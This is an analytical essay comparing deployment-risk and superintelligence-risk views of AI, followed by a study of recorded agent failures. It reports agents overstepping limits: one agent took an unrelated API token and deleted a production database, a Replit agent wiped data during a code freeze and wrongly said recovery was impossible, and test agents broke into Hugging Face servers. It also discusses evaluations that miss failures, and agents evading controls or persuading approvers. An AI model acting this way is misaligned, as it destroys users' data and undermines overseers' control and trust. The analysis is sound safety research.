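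He also worried about failures that many organisations would share. He imagined nuclear power stations in 2052 running on software with the same hidden flaw. After two decades without trouble, several fail in the same year, and everyone who knew how to run them by hand has retired or died. This concern still applies to agents, since most of them depend on a few families of models.

Zimmerman wanted to fix the problems with better AI, and he thought each one could support a billion-dollar company. Today's supporters of the deployment view are more likely to ask whether the agent needs to be able to send notices at all.

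### Newport's strong form

Cal Newport made the strong version of this case in September 2026 in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, a response to the warnings from Anthropic staff. He first argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligence. He writes that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He regards recursive self-improvement as a story that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with the technical details.

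One reader replied that the leading models couldn't score better than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language, in early 2026 but had solved it by September. Rapid progress on a benchmark makes it harder to be sure that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", even though it doesn't make a system superintelligent. The strong form of the argument depends on being fairly sure that superintelligence is that far away.

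Newport's second point is that trying to build superintelligence causes harm even if nobody ever builds it, because people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. His example is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was putting through a hacking test broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. He compares the test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one will avoid crashing for long enough. He concedes that OpenAI's plans to sell shares may also have played a part. This is the most useful of his three points because it doesn't depend on the first. If superintelligence is possible, belief in the race could make companies careless with something much more dangerous.

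The third point is that the harms are avoidable. Newport argues that AI for predicting protein structures or driving cars has little to do with language models, and that the language-model companies could make useful products under common-sense safety rules. But he thinks the companies are too committed to superintelligence to reform themselves, so he wants outside intervention.

Newport's concern is narrower than careless deployment in general. In his first essay that month, he wrote that millions of programmers use coding agents without anyone fearing they will go rogue. He is alarmed by agents that combine hacking tools, a model stripped of its guardrails, few limits on their actions, and days to run without supervision. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could give up such agents and lose almost none of their projected revenue. That may be true of the hacking tools, but it is hardly true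 of the long unsupervised runs, because companies want agents that can finish long jobs.

As evidence that ordinary agents are safe, Newport cites an OpenAI scan of "tens of millions" of records of coding agents at work, which found no high-severity incidents. If the scan could detect every serious incident, finding none in even ten million records would put the true rate below about one in three million, with 95% confidence. OpenAI was checking its own product, and programmers supervise their agents more closely than a letting agency would. Still, the result is evidence against the view that every agent now in use is likely to cause a disaster.

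### AI as a kind of bureaucracy

Another argument for the deployment view starts from what kind of thing AI is. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi group AI with markets and bureaucracies, as a systematic way of reorganising relations among people. They build on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which called the discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived".

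Markets, bureaucracies and language models make a complicated world manageable by discarding most of the detail. A market reduces everything about a product to a price, a census reduces a family to a few categories, and a language model reduces a huge body of text to statistical patterns. Farrell and Shalizi call this kind of summary a coarse-graining, and ask what it loses and who gains from the loss. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain to raise it to a better grade. The farmers who had sold them the poor grain felt robbed, but struggled to explain how.

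One reason for the first premise is that a statistical model trained to do well on average does worse on rare cases in exchange for doing better on common ones, and may give no sign that it has met a rare one. An official who meets a case that the rule's writers didn't foresee can rethink what the rule is for, but software applies the categories it already has, sometimes with great confidence. For example, a letting agent's software may misjudge a tenant who pays rent through a charity in three irregular instalments.

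Farrell and Shalizi also offer some support for Newport's second point from outside the AI companies. One of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US federal government, whether dismissing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell says that such thinking was only one of the causes. We can't tell from a single conversation how much it mattered, but this person did use a forecast about AI to dismiss a present risk.

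The comparison with bureaucracy doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible, and Farrell and Shalizi say they aren't trying to predict the future. It also doesn't refute MIRI's argument, which requires only a system that keeps steering towards an outcome, whether or not it wants anything. An agent can look for another way into a server when the first is closed, which a market price can't do. So the comparison works better for a language model that summarises an organisation's files than for an agent that acts on them.

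### The moderate form

People can hold the moderate form without any theory of what AI is. Gupta, one of the ethicists in TechTarget's *AI existential risk*, complained in 2023 that talk of doomsday uses up time and resources and confuses the discussion that policymakers need. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, writing in 2025, expected advanced AI, as it spread through daily life, to make millions of small mistakes that would add up to something massive. He also worried about surveillance, job losses and concentrated power, none of which depends on AI progress stopping soon.

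### Whether "it exists now" means "it matters more"

Zimmerman wrote that dumb AI was the bigger risk "principally because the former actually exists". That doesn't follow, because a harm that is already happening is certain but may still be smaller than one that is only possible. In 2018 influenza was killing people and Covid-19 didn't exist, but that was no reason to put off planning for a pandemic.

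Supporters of the deployment view can repair the argument in a few ways, such as by pointing out that ordinary institutions can also do enormous damage. Farrell and Shalizi recall that in Maoist China, exaggerated harvest figures led the central authorities to take crops that people needed, and more than 30 million starved. A 0.4% chance of human extinction has about the same expected death toll. The famine shows how badly an organisation can fail when it acts on false summaries, although no failure of an AI agent has done anywhere near as much harm.

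Zimmerman himself had a better reason for not waiting. The Colonial Pipeline's chief executive said the company couldn't switch to manual operation when hackers attacked it, because the people who knew how had retired or died. An organisation that leaves an agent in charge for long enough may lose the staff who could take over from it.

The most persuasive way to repair the argument is to point out that people can check the results of work on careless deployment. The letting agency can take away the agent's permission to send notices and see within a month whether complaints fall. Nobody can check a programme to prevent extinction this way. A modest but dependable improvement can be a better use of effort than a huge one that may never come.

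This supports taking cheap, proven measures now, but anyone who holds the moderate form still has to judge the odds of superintelligence. Farrell admits as much in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, where he says that present social shocks look like "irrelevant froth" to anyone convinced that humanity may not survive the next couple of decades. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, and thinks a treaty or research programme could bring it down to 9%, will find it very hard to rank late fees above that reduction. Putting present harms first requires either much lower odds or good reason to think that nothing would change them.

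### When nobody can check the agent's work

Human review is already weakening. While testing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Lee often didn't understand the commands it asked to run, and soon gave it blanket permission for many of them. Willison, who passed on Rehberger's warning, once had a rule against adding code to a project unless he could explain it to somebody else. About a year later, in a post that Dustycloud's *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* quotes, he admitted that he no longer reviewed every line, even for production software, because the agents had become more reliable.

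So a better agent can do more harm. In the letting agency, a clerk who catches nine of every ten errors lets five of the 50 through. If a new model makes only ten errors, but the agency stops checking because the model is so good, all ten get through. Bringing the checking back isn't easy either. As Untangled's *How does your organization know it's wrong* points out, checking an AI's analysis often means asking an AI, or asking a person who has spent months getting used to what AI produces.

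A reader of Understanding AI took the objection further, arguing that a sealed environment works only if the agent can't hack its way out, and human approval only if the agent can't talk people into approving its plans.

Lee's essay answers part of this well. Limits on permissions hold whether or not anyone understands what the agent is doing. For large decisions, people can refuse any proposal they don't understand. A factory takes months or years to build, so spending a week reading the plans adds little delay. A company can also keep an agent out of any area where it can't check the agent's work.

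The answer is weaker when the job requires the dangerous permission, or when a delay would do more harm than it would in a factory. A payroll agent has to be able to pay people, and a company defending its network can't take a week over each decision. Lee also says near the end of the essay that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence. His safeguards can work well against agents that can't break them, but he leaves open whether they would hold against a much more capable system.

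### The organisation or the system

Newport blamed the Hugging Face intrusion on OpenAI's "sloppiness", while a discussion at Astral Codex Ten treated it as a perfect example of an AI pursuing a goal in ways nobody intended. These explanations can both be true, though people often argue as if they had to choose between them. In the tenants' case, the agency was wrong to let the agent send notices and the agent was wrong about the date, and correcting either mistake would have prevented the harm. Newport's own explanation includes a fact about the system, since he thinks OpenAI needed to be careful because the output of language models is unpredictable.

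OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model trained for long tasks, then paused access after seeing new kinds of failure. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Before restoring access, OpenAI worked on both the model's alignment over long tasks and the safeguards around it, adding monitoring of whole runs and giving users more control.

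Supporters of the deployment view can accept that the model contributed and still insist that the organisation should answer for the result. Unlike an agent, a company can pay compensation, lose a licence or dismiss a manager. If "the AI went rogue" counted as an excuse, companies would have less reason to take care. This argument is convincing as a principle for courts and regulators.

Holding OpenAI responsible is less helpful for deciding what researchers should study, because it gives the company a motive to prevent failures without showing how to do so. The company had run its existing evaluations before its staff began using the long-running model, but those evaluations didn't detect the failures that appeared in use.

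## Views that treat the two dangers as connected

Some researchers see no need to choose between the two accounts, just as OpenAI didn't have to decide whether its long-running model or its safeguards were at fault before working on both. They disagree, though, about what connects careless deployment with superintelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI does damage when organisations deploy it, so careful deployment protects against both dangers. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks many smaller failures could add up to a catastrophe as permanent as a machine takeover. Others point to common causes, such as competition between companies, weak oversight and the lack of a reliable alignment method.

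### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Their forecast depends on separating stages that people tend to confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns a method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. A breakthrough can suddenly speed up invention, but the later stages have their own limits. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station,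 electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most used decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing relied partly on treatment that doctors had already started. Learning from experience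 is also slower when errors hurt people, which helps to explain why self-driving cars took over two decades to develop.

The essay connects the two dangers through power. Supporters of the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from acquiring power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from acquiring that power. They accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely, but think that what a system can do to the world also depends on the accounts, machines and authority that organisations give it. Their methods include least privilege, automatic shut-offs, audits and reversible actions. On this account, careless deployment is the most likely way for people to lose control of AI, if they ever do.

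Narayanan and Kapoor also think a dangerously misaligned machine would fail long before anyone gave it an important job. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This argument is persuasive for systems that take orders too literally, but much less so for a system that behaves well only while it is being tested. They call such deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect it. But OpenAI's evaluations missed the failures that later appeared in its long-running model, so passing early tests is weaker evidence of safety than they assume.

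### Why they put resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers face a dilemma, because a defence against one danger can make the other worse. Letting only a few closely watched organisations build powerful AI makes sense if superintelligence is coming. If it isn't, the policy gives those organisations a great deal of power and leaves many products dependent on the same models, so one flaw affects them all. Releasing models openly reduces these problems but is more dangerous if superintelligence is coming.

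They therefore recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Much of this would help in either case: early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. But they also favour open models and competition among regulators, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course may be difficult with open models, since nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

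The essay leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs deeper analysis. This is a large gap in an argument about who gives power to machines, because armed forces compete with one another and outsiders can't easily check how careful they are.

### Whether slow institutions can hold back a system that acts for itself

The main reply from the other side is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*. In that scenario, which appeared in the same month as the essay, AI takes over AI research and progress then accelerates rapidly. The team argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users of AI, whereas the boldest users determine how quickly it is adopted. A hospital may spend years approving a sepsis tool, but its doctors can consult ChatGPT without asking anyone. The team cites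 a study that found 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered later that year in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such figures mix serious uses with mundane ones. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys probably counted different things, and neither shows how often a doctor acted on bad advice.

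The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with the AI companies rather than doctors, however. These companies face little regulation and are the quickest to use their own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic adds that full self-improvement has not arrived and isn't inevitable, but could come before most institutions are prepared for it. If research accelerates inside a few companies, hospital approval procedures won't slow it down. A superintelligence that emerged from this research could then help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

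The comparison with electricity seems weakest here because an agent, unlike a dynamo, might redesign the organization that uses it or get into another one. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face had not chosen to deploy them, so adopting agents more slowly would not have protected it.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. A program that becomes twice as good at chemistry still has to wait for the patients in a drug trial to respond. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will compress a century of medical progress into a few years. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because a single copy with the wrong access might be able to escape its operators without spreading through the economy.

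Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that Hugging Face's own security was also an external limit, and that strengthening such defences is what they mean by resilience. Whether those defences are enough depends on how good the attacker can become. The AI Futures Project borrows a joke about computer security, in which a good password is enough against ordinary criminals but useless against Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. It agrees that external controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but doubts that they would hold against something far more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor think control without alignment is possible and not particularly hard, but they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

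The two sides also disagree about how to treat a danger that nobody can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research might settle the matter. Astronomers were in that position in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth and then ruled out an impact with better measurements. The AI Futures Project answers that in early 2020 a Covid-19 pandemic also depended on unproven assumptions, and people who waited for proof acted too late. This seems right on this point, since a risk that may be zero may also be large. Narayanan and Kapoor make a more defensible political claim, that a government needs a better justification than a disputed forecast before it restricts what people may do.

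### The restatement of November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* when they announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation. They place participants in the debate on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and its effects.

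People at the top left take the potential seriously but not the bottlenecks. They include many AI chief executives and, somewhat to the surprise of Kapoor and his colleagues, some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to keep society safe mainly by slowing down capabilities. People at the bottom right understand the bottlenecks but treat existing professions and institutions as fixed, and try to limit the adoption of AI. Kapoor and his colleagues put themselves at the top right. For example, a person at the bottom right might respond to the claim that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases by saying that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his colleagues agree, but they also ask how to make the trials faster.

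MIRI fits reasonably well at the top left. The moderate form of the deployment view fits poorly at the bottom right, because its supporters can welcome a lot of change and still want someone to check the rent notices.

Self-improvement gets much more attention now than in 2025, when the original essay gave it little space because Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it to lead to superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues now say they take it seriously, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the papers from the first round. Kapoor and colleagues still think human and organisational change will set the pace, so their expectations have changed less than what they monitor, but the tests could show that they were wrong. They also call resilience the most neglected defence and alignment only one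 part of a broad portfolio.

### How smaller failures could add up

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of trust than about a machine takeover, but they think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that they could. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover. Kasirzadeh calls the risk decisive if it comes from one sudden event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. It is accumulative if smaller disruptions weaken institutions over years, until a shock they might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

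Disruptions spread through the connections between systems, as when one AI's error becomes another's input or a failed power station overloads its neighbours. Each disruption also leaves less capacity to correct the next one. Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of disruptions to that of greenhouse gases, where no single emission matters much but the total does.

Her main example takes place in 2040. By then, fake videos and targeted propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals can take over badly secured household devices. Companies have introduced AI so quickly that nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone. Then somebody uses AI to attack power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.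 Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The last link is the weakest. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without finishing off humanity by saying that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when a regional outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a crisis spreads, but not why nobody could recover from it. The pandemic did not end civilisation, and connections also help with repairs, because a country that still has power can send engineers and equipment to one that doesn't. The collapse would be permanent only if something kept the survivors from ever rebuilding, as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might. Either could also happen without years of accumulated failures, although weak institutions would make it more likely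 and harder to contain.

Suppose the attack on the grids has a one-in-ten chance of happening, that it would lead to a major war one time in ten, and that such a war would prevent recovery one time in a hundred. The chance of a major war by this route is then one in 100, and the chance of permanent collapse is one in 10,000. The numbers are invented, but they show how much less likely the outcome is if the collapse has to be permanent. Kasirzadeh also allows a weaker reading, in which accumulated failures lead to a catastrophe that people eventually recover from. That reading is easier to believe, and such a catastrophe would still be far worse than anything an AI agent has done so far.

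Careless deployment also explains only part of this scenario. An attacker sets off the collapse, and much of the earlier manipulation and surveillance is deliberate. Carelessness accounts for the hasty automation and some of the insecure devices. Without an attacker, the shock could still come from the nuclear power stations Zimmerman imagines, and recovery would be slower because no one could run them by hand.

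The two kinds of risk call for different precautions. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, with international monitoring, to guard against a decisive catastrophe. For accumulating damage, she proposes a network of regulators that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. They would have to notice when the damage was nearing a critical threshold, but the paper leaves open how to find that threshold. Estimating how much distrust a country can survive, for example, is much harder than checking a bank's capital.

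### Shared causes and the joint statement

If the two dangers share causes, people who disagree about superintelligence should still want many of the same things done now. In July 2025, Kapoor, Carlini and an *AI 2027* author spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement with Kapoor, Narayanan and three of the *AI 2027* authors. Asterisk published it on 12 November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

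The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can therefore do virtually everything they can, but faster and more cheaply. Both teams agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade. They also thought AI might soon beat experts on most existing benchmarks but still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029.

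Some of this already looks too cautious. They expected that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool that couldn't work independently for long, a description that doesn't fit today's strongest coding agents well. According to a commenter in the online discussion *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Whether today's agents meet that condition depends on how reliable one expects such an assistant to be.

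On causes, the two teams agreed most clearly about alignment. Both considered it unsolved even for current systems and expected AI to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. They concluded that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. This rule applies to both a letting agency and an AI company, although the agency has far less power to give an AI system. The Asterisk statement also opposes giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions.

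Weak oversight is another cause the two dangers share. Both teams wanted independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow what the companies are doing. They agreed that rapidly improving AI in secret would be dangerous, even if it didn't lead to superintelligence. Outsiders can't correct a problem they don't know about, whether it is a faulty payroll agent or an intelligence explosion.

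Both camps recognise competition as a cause of danger, but the shared-causes view is limited because the two dangers may not have the same remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor point to steamboats, mines and meatpacking, where companies competed by neglecting safety because much of the harm fell on other people. The letting agency avoids hiring a clerk for the same reason, and Coxon feared that competition would eventually make Anthropic compromise on safety. Regulation ended the earlier races by making the companies pay for the harm, but steamboat companies could have many accidents before legislators got the rules right. If MIRI is correct that people get only one try with superintelligence, rules made after an accident will be too late.

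The teams still disagreed about the timetable. The three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years. They think developers can't create strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. The *AI 2027* authors expect the decisive acceleration to happen inside the companies, once AI has fully automated AI research.

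This affects how much they rely on permissions and monitoring. Both teams would give the letting agency much the same advice. For a company whose agents do most of its AI research, Narayanan and Kapoor would still put much of their trust in controls outside the model. *AI 2027* would support those controls too, but mainly to gain time to solve alignment, because it expects the controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

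## What recorded agent failures show

Almost everyone in this dispute advises organisations to keep an agent's permissions narrow. In April 2026, an AI agent with broad permissions deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The deletion took nine seconds. The case is unusually well documented because PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and the company that hosted the data both published accounts within days.

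### The PocketOS deletion

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane says he was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it encountered a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the block of storage that holds a database. To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets one program give commands to another. It found one in a file unrelated to the task.

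PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses at Railway, its hosting company. The token could also delete storage, in the live system as well as the test copy. The agent sent Railway a single command, and Railway's software deleted the volume without asking anyone to confirm. The volume held both the live data and the backups Crane relied on. The newest copy he could still find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff couldn't see their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

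Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", and he called 23 April the day before the incident, so it took place on Friday 24 April. Two press reports imply that it happened on Saturday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, and Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, places Monday two days after it.

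Reports also differ on whether PocketOS lost any data for good, but it appears to have lost none. Crane first posted that three months of reservations were gone, which was true of the old backup he was working from, but Railway keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the customer is back "with all their data". Crane confirmed the recovery in a post that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* dates to 27 April. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, still lists "significant data loss".

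PocketOS was probably lucky to get its data back. Crane said Railway restored it within half an hour once its chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in, but by then the outage had lasted more than 30 hours and Crane had complained publicly. Another Railway customer, persone950, later asked for help in the support thread *Database Recovery* after someone deleted a production database by mistake. Railway's support bot answered that the company does not recover data lost to "user-initiated actions".

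### Who could have prevented it

Several things had to go wrong before PocketOS lost its data, and more than one company could have prevented most of them.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The agent guessed that deleting a volume would fix the credential problem and affect only the test copy | Anthropic, by training a model that stops and asks |
| Written rules against destructive commands did not stop the agent | Cursor, which advertised guardrails for production systems |
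| Nobody had to approve the command | Cursor, and PocketOS, which set up the tool |
| The token could do far more than its job required, and the agent could read the file it was in | Railway, which designed the tokens, and PocketOS, which created and stored this one |
| Railway's software deleted the volume at once, although its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action | Railway |
| The backups that PocketOS relied on were in the same volume as the data | Railway, and PocketOS, which had no recent copy elsewhere |

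Only the first row mainly concerns the model. A token with narrower permissions, a delay before deletion or a recent backup elsewhere would probably have reduced the incident to an inconvenience, whatever the agent guessed. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the route the agent used.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project, but admitted that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. American Legal Blogger (2026) suggests that whoever set up Cursor may have left out the approval step through "over-reliance or hubris". Crane says in his defence that he was paying for a leading model and had given it explicit safety rules. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News. His complaint is fair as a criticism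 of how companies advertise these products, but he had relied on instructions where he needed to limit permissions.

Nearly everyone telling the story has a stake in it. Crane blamed his two suppliers, while Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI". ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* concludes that the failure was in everything around the model, and ServiceNow benefits from that conclusion because it sells software for controlling agents. The conclusion also understates the model's fault, because the agent went outside its task to find a token for a deletion that nobody wanted.

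The agent's own explanation is the most quoted evidence in the case, and the weakest. When Crane asked for it, the agent listed the rules it had broken, and newspapers called this a confession. ServiceNow points out that such an explanation may have no causal connection to what happened, because a language model can write a convincing account of an action whatever led to it. The one safety rule that the agent quoted at length was about commands in Git, a system for managing versions of code, and didn't mention storage. The session log and the command itself are better evidence.

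### Replit and DataTalks.Club

The Replit deletion of July 2025 also involved an instruction that failed. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the database, but the rollback worked, according to his posts in LatestLY. Replit had supplied both the agent and the platform it ran on, so it could hardly blame another supplier. SFist (2025) quotes its chief executive, Amjad Masad, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and announcing that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, which replaced an instruction with a limit on access.

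At DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, the deployer, Alexey Grigorev, had removed the safeguard himself. He explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he was using Claude Code and Terraform to move another of his websites to Amazon's cloud. Terraform is a program that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. Fortune (2026) traces the failure to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which made the automation misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. The agent erased the course platform's network, services and database.

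Terraform makes a plan and then carries it out as a separate step, so that a person can review the plan first. Grigorev had let the agent do both steps, according to a passage quoted in the online discussion *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026). He teaches Terraform, so he already knew what the review was for. He recovered the data with Amazon's help, and blames himself in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

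All three organisations got their data back because a copy survived, though in each case every recent copy at first seemed lost.

### What the incident collections contain

Three well-publicised deletions show how such failures happen, but they are too few to show whether the pattern is typical, so several research teams have collected incidents more systematically. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) built ROGUE-AI, a system in which AI agents searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Other agents compared each report with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own investigation.

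Of the 253 reports, 168 were correct as recorded, 76 needed a correction, two conflicted with their sources and seven remained unconfirmed. One of the two false reports was that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

The team kept 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. Researchers had staged 89 of these as attacks on real products, 28 came from companies' evaluations and 10 from reports of attack campaigns. The remaining 72 caused harm in the wild, and 62 of those had no attacker. In those 62, an agent was doing its job and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. The most common causes among the 72 were acting on the wrong target (23 cases) and taking a drastic step that a human process would have checked first (21). Only seven involved an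 agent breaking an explicit instruction. AI models assigned these labels, and one author checked 30 random incidents and agreed with the attacker and cause labels in all of them.

Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Of the 90 incidents without an attacker, 28 caused no real-world harm, and nearly all of those came from companies' evaluations. At most 13 of the 62 harmful incidents date from 2025 and at least 49 from 2026, so evaluations can't explain the whole increase.

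Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, looked further back and included more kinds of event. They searched 17 types of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Every record has a supporting quotation, and a second person checked all the labels. A generative AI system took the action in 336 records, and somebody suffered actual harm in 81 of those.

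That is 24%, but Kumar and colleagues warn that it doesn't measure the risk of using an agent. Across the whole registry, five of the 285 records of weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated involved actual harm, compared with 179 of the 202 records of observed attacks and accidental failures. The percentage therefore depends mostly on how many records of each kind the registry contains. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the percentage to 40%. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

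The two collections differ in how often an attacker is involved. In the registry, 34 of the 81 harmful cases (42%) are failures without an adversary, compared with 86% in ROGUE-AI. The most likely reason is that ROGUE-AI excludes agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, while the registry includes misuse. Most recorded harm from agents working for legitimate users seems to be accidental, but accidents may not be the majority once criminals' agents are counted.

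Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, found 950 candidate cases in two public databases of AI incidents, checked them against news reports and kept 695. They define an agent so broadly that the collection includes ordinary chatbots, Alexa speakers and Tesla's Autopilot. In 453 cases a person took part at every step, so the other 242 are closer to the agents discussed here. The study's more useful finding is that what people could see, stop or undo depended on how someone had set up the system as well as on the model. A journalist whose chatbot told him it loved him could close the window, whereas Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it had happened.

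### Testing the causes

Incident reports usually give an untested cause. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested causes by rebuilding 96 of their incidents on isolated computers, each with a control version that lacked the hazard identified in the report. In the rebuilt Replit incident, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search function during a code freeze, and running the project's tests wipes 1,206 production records. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions.

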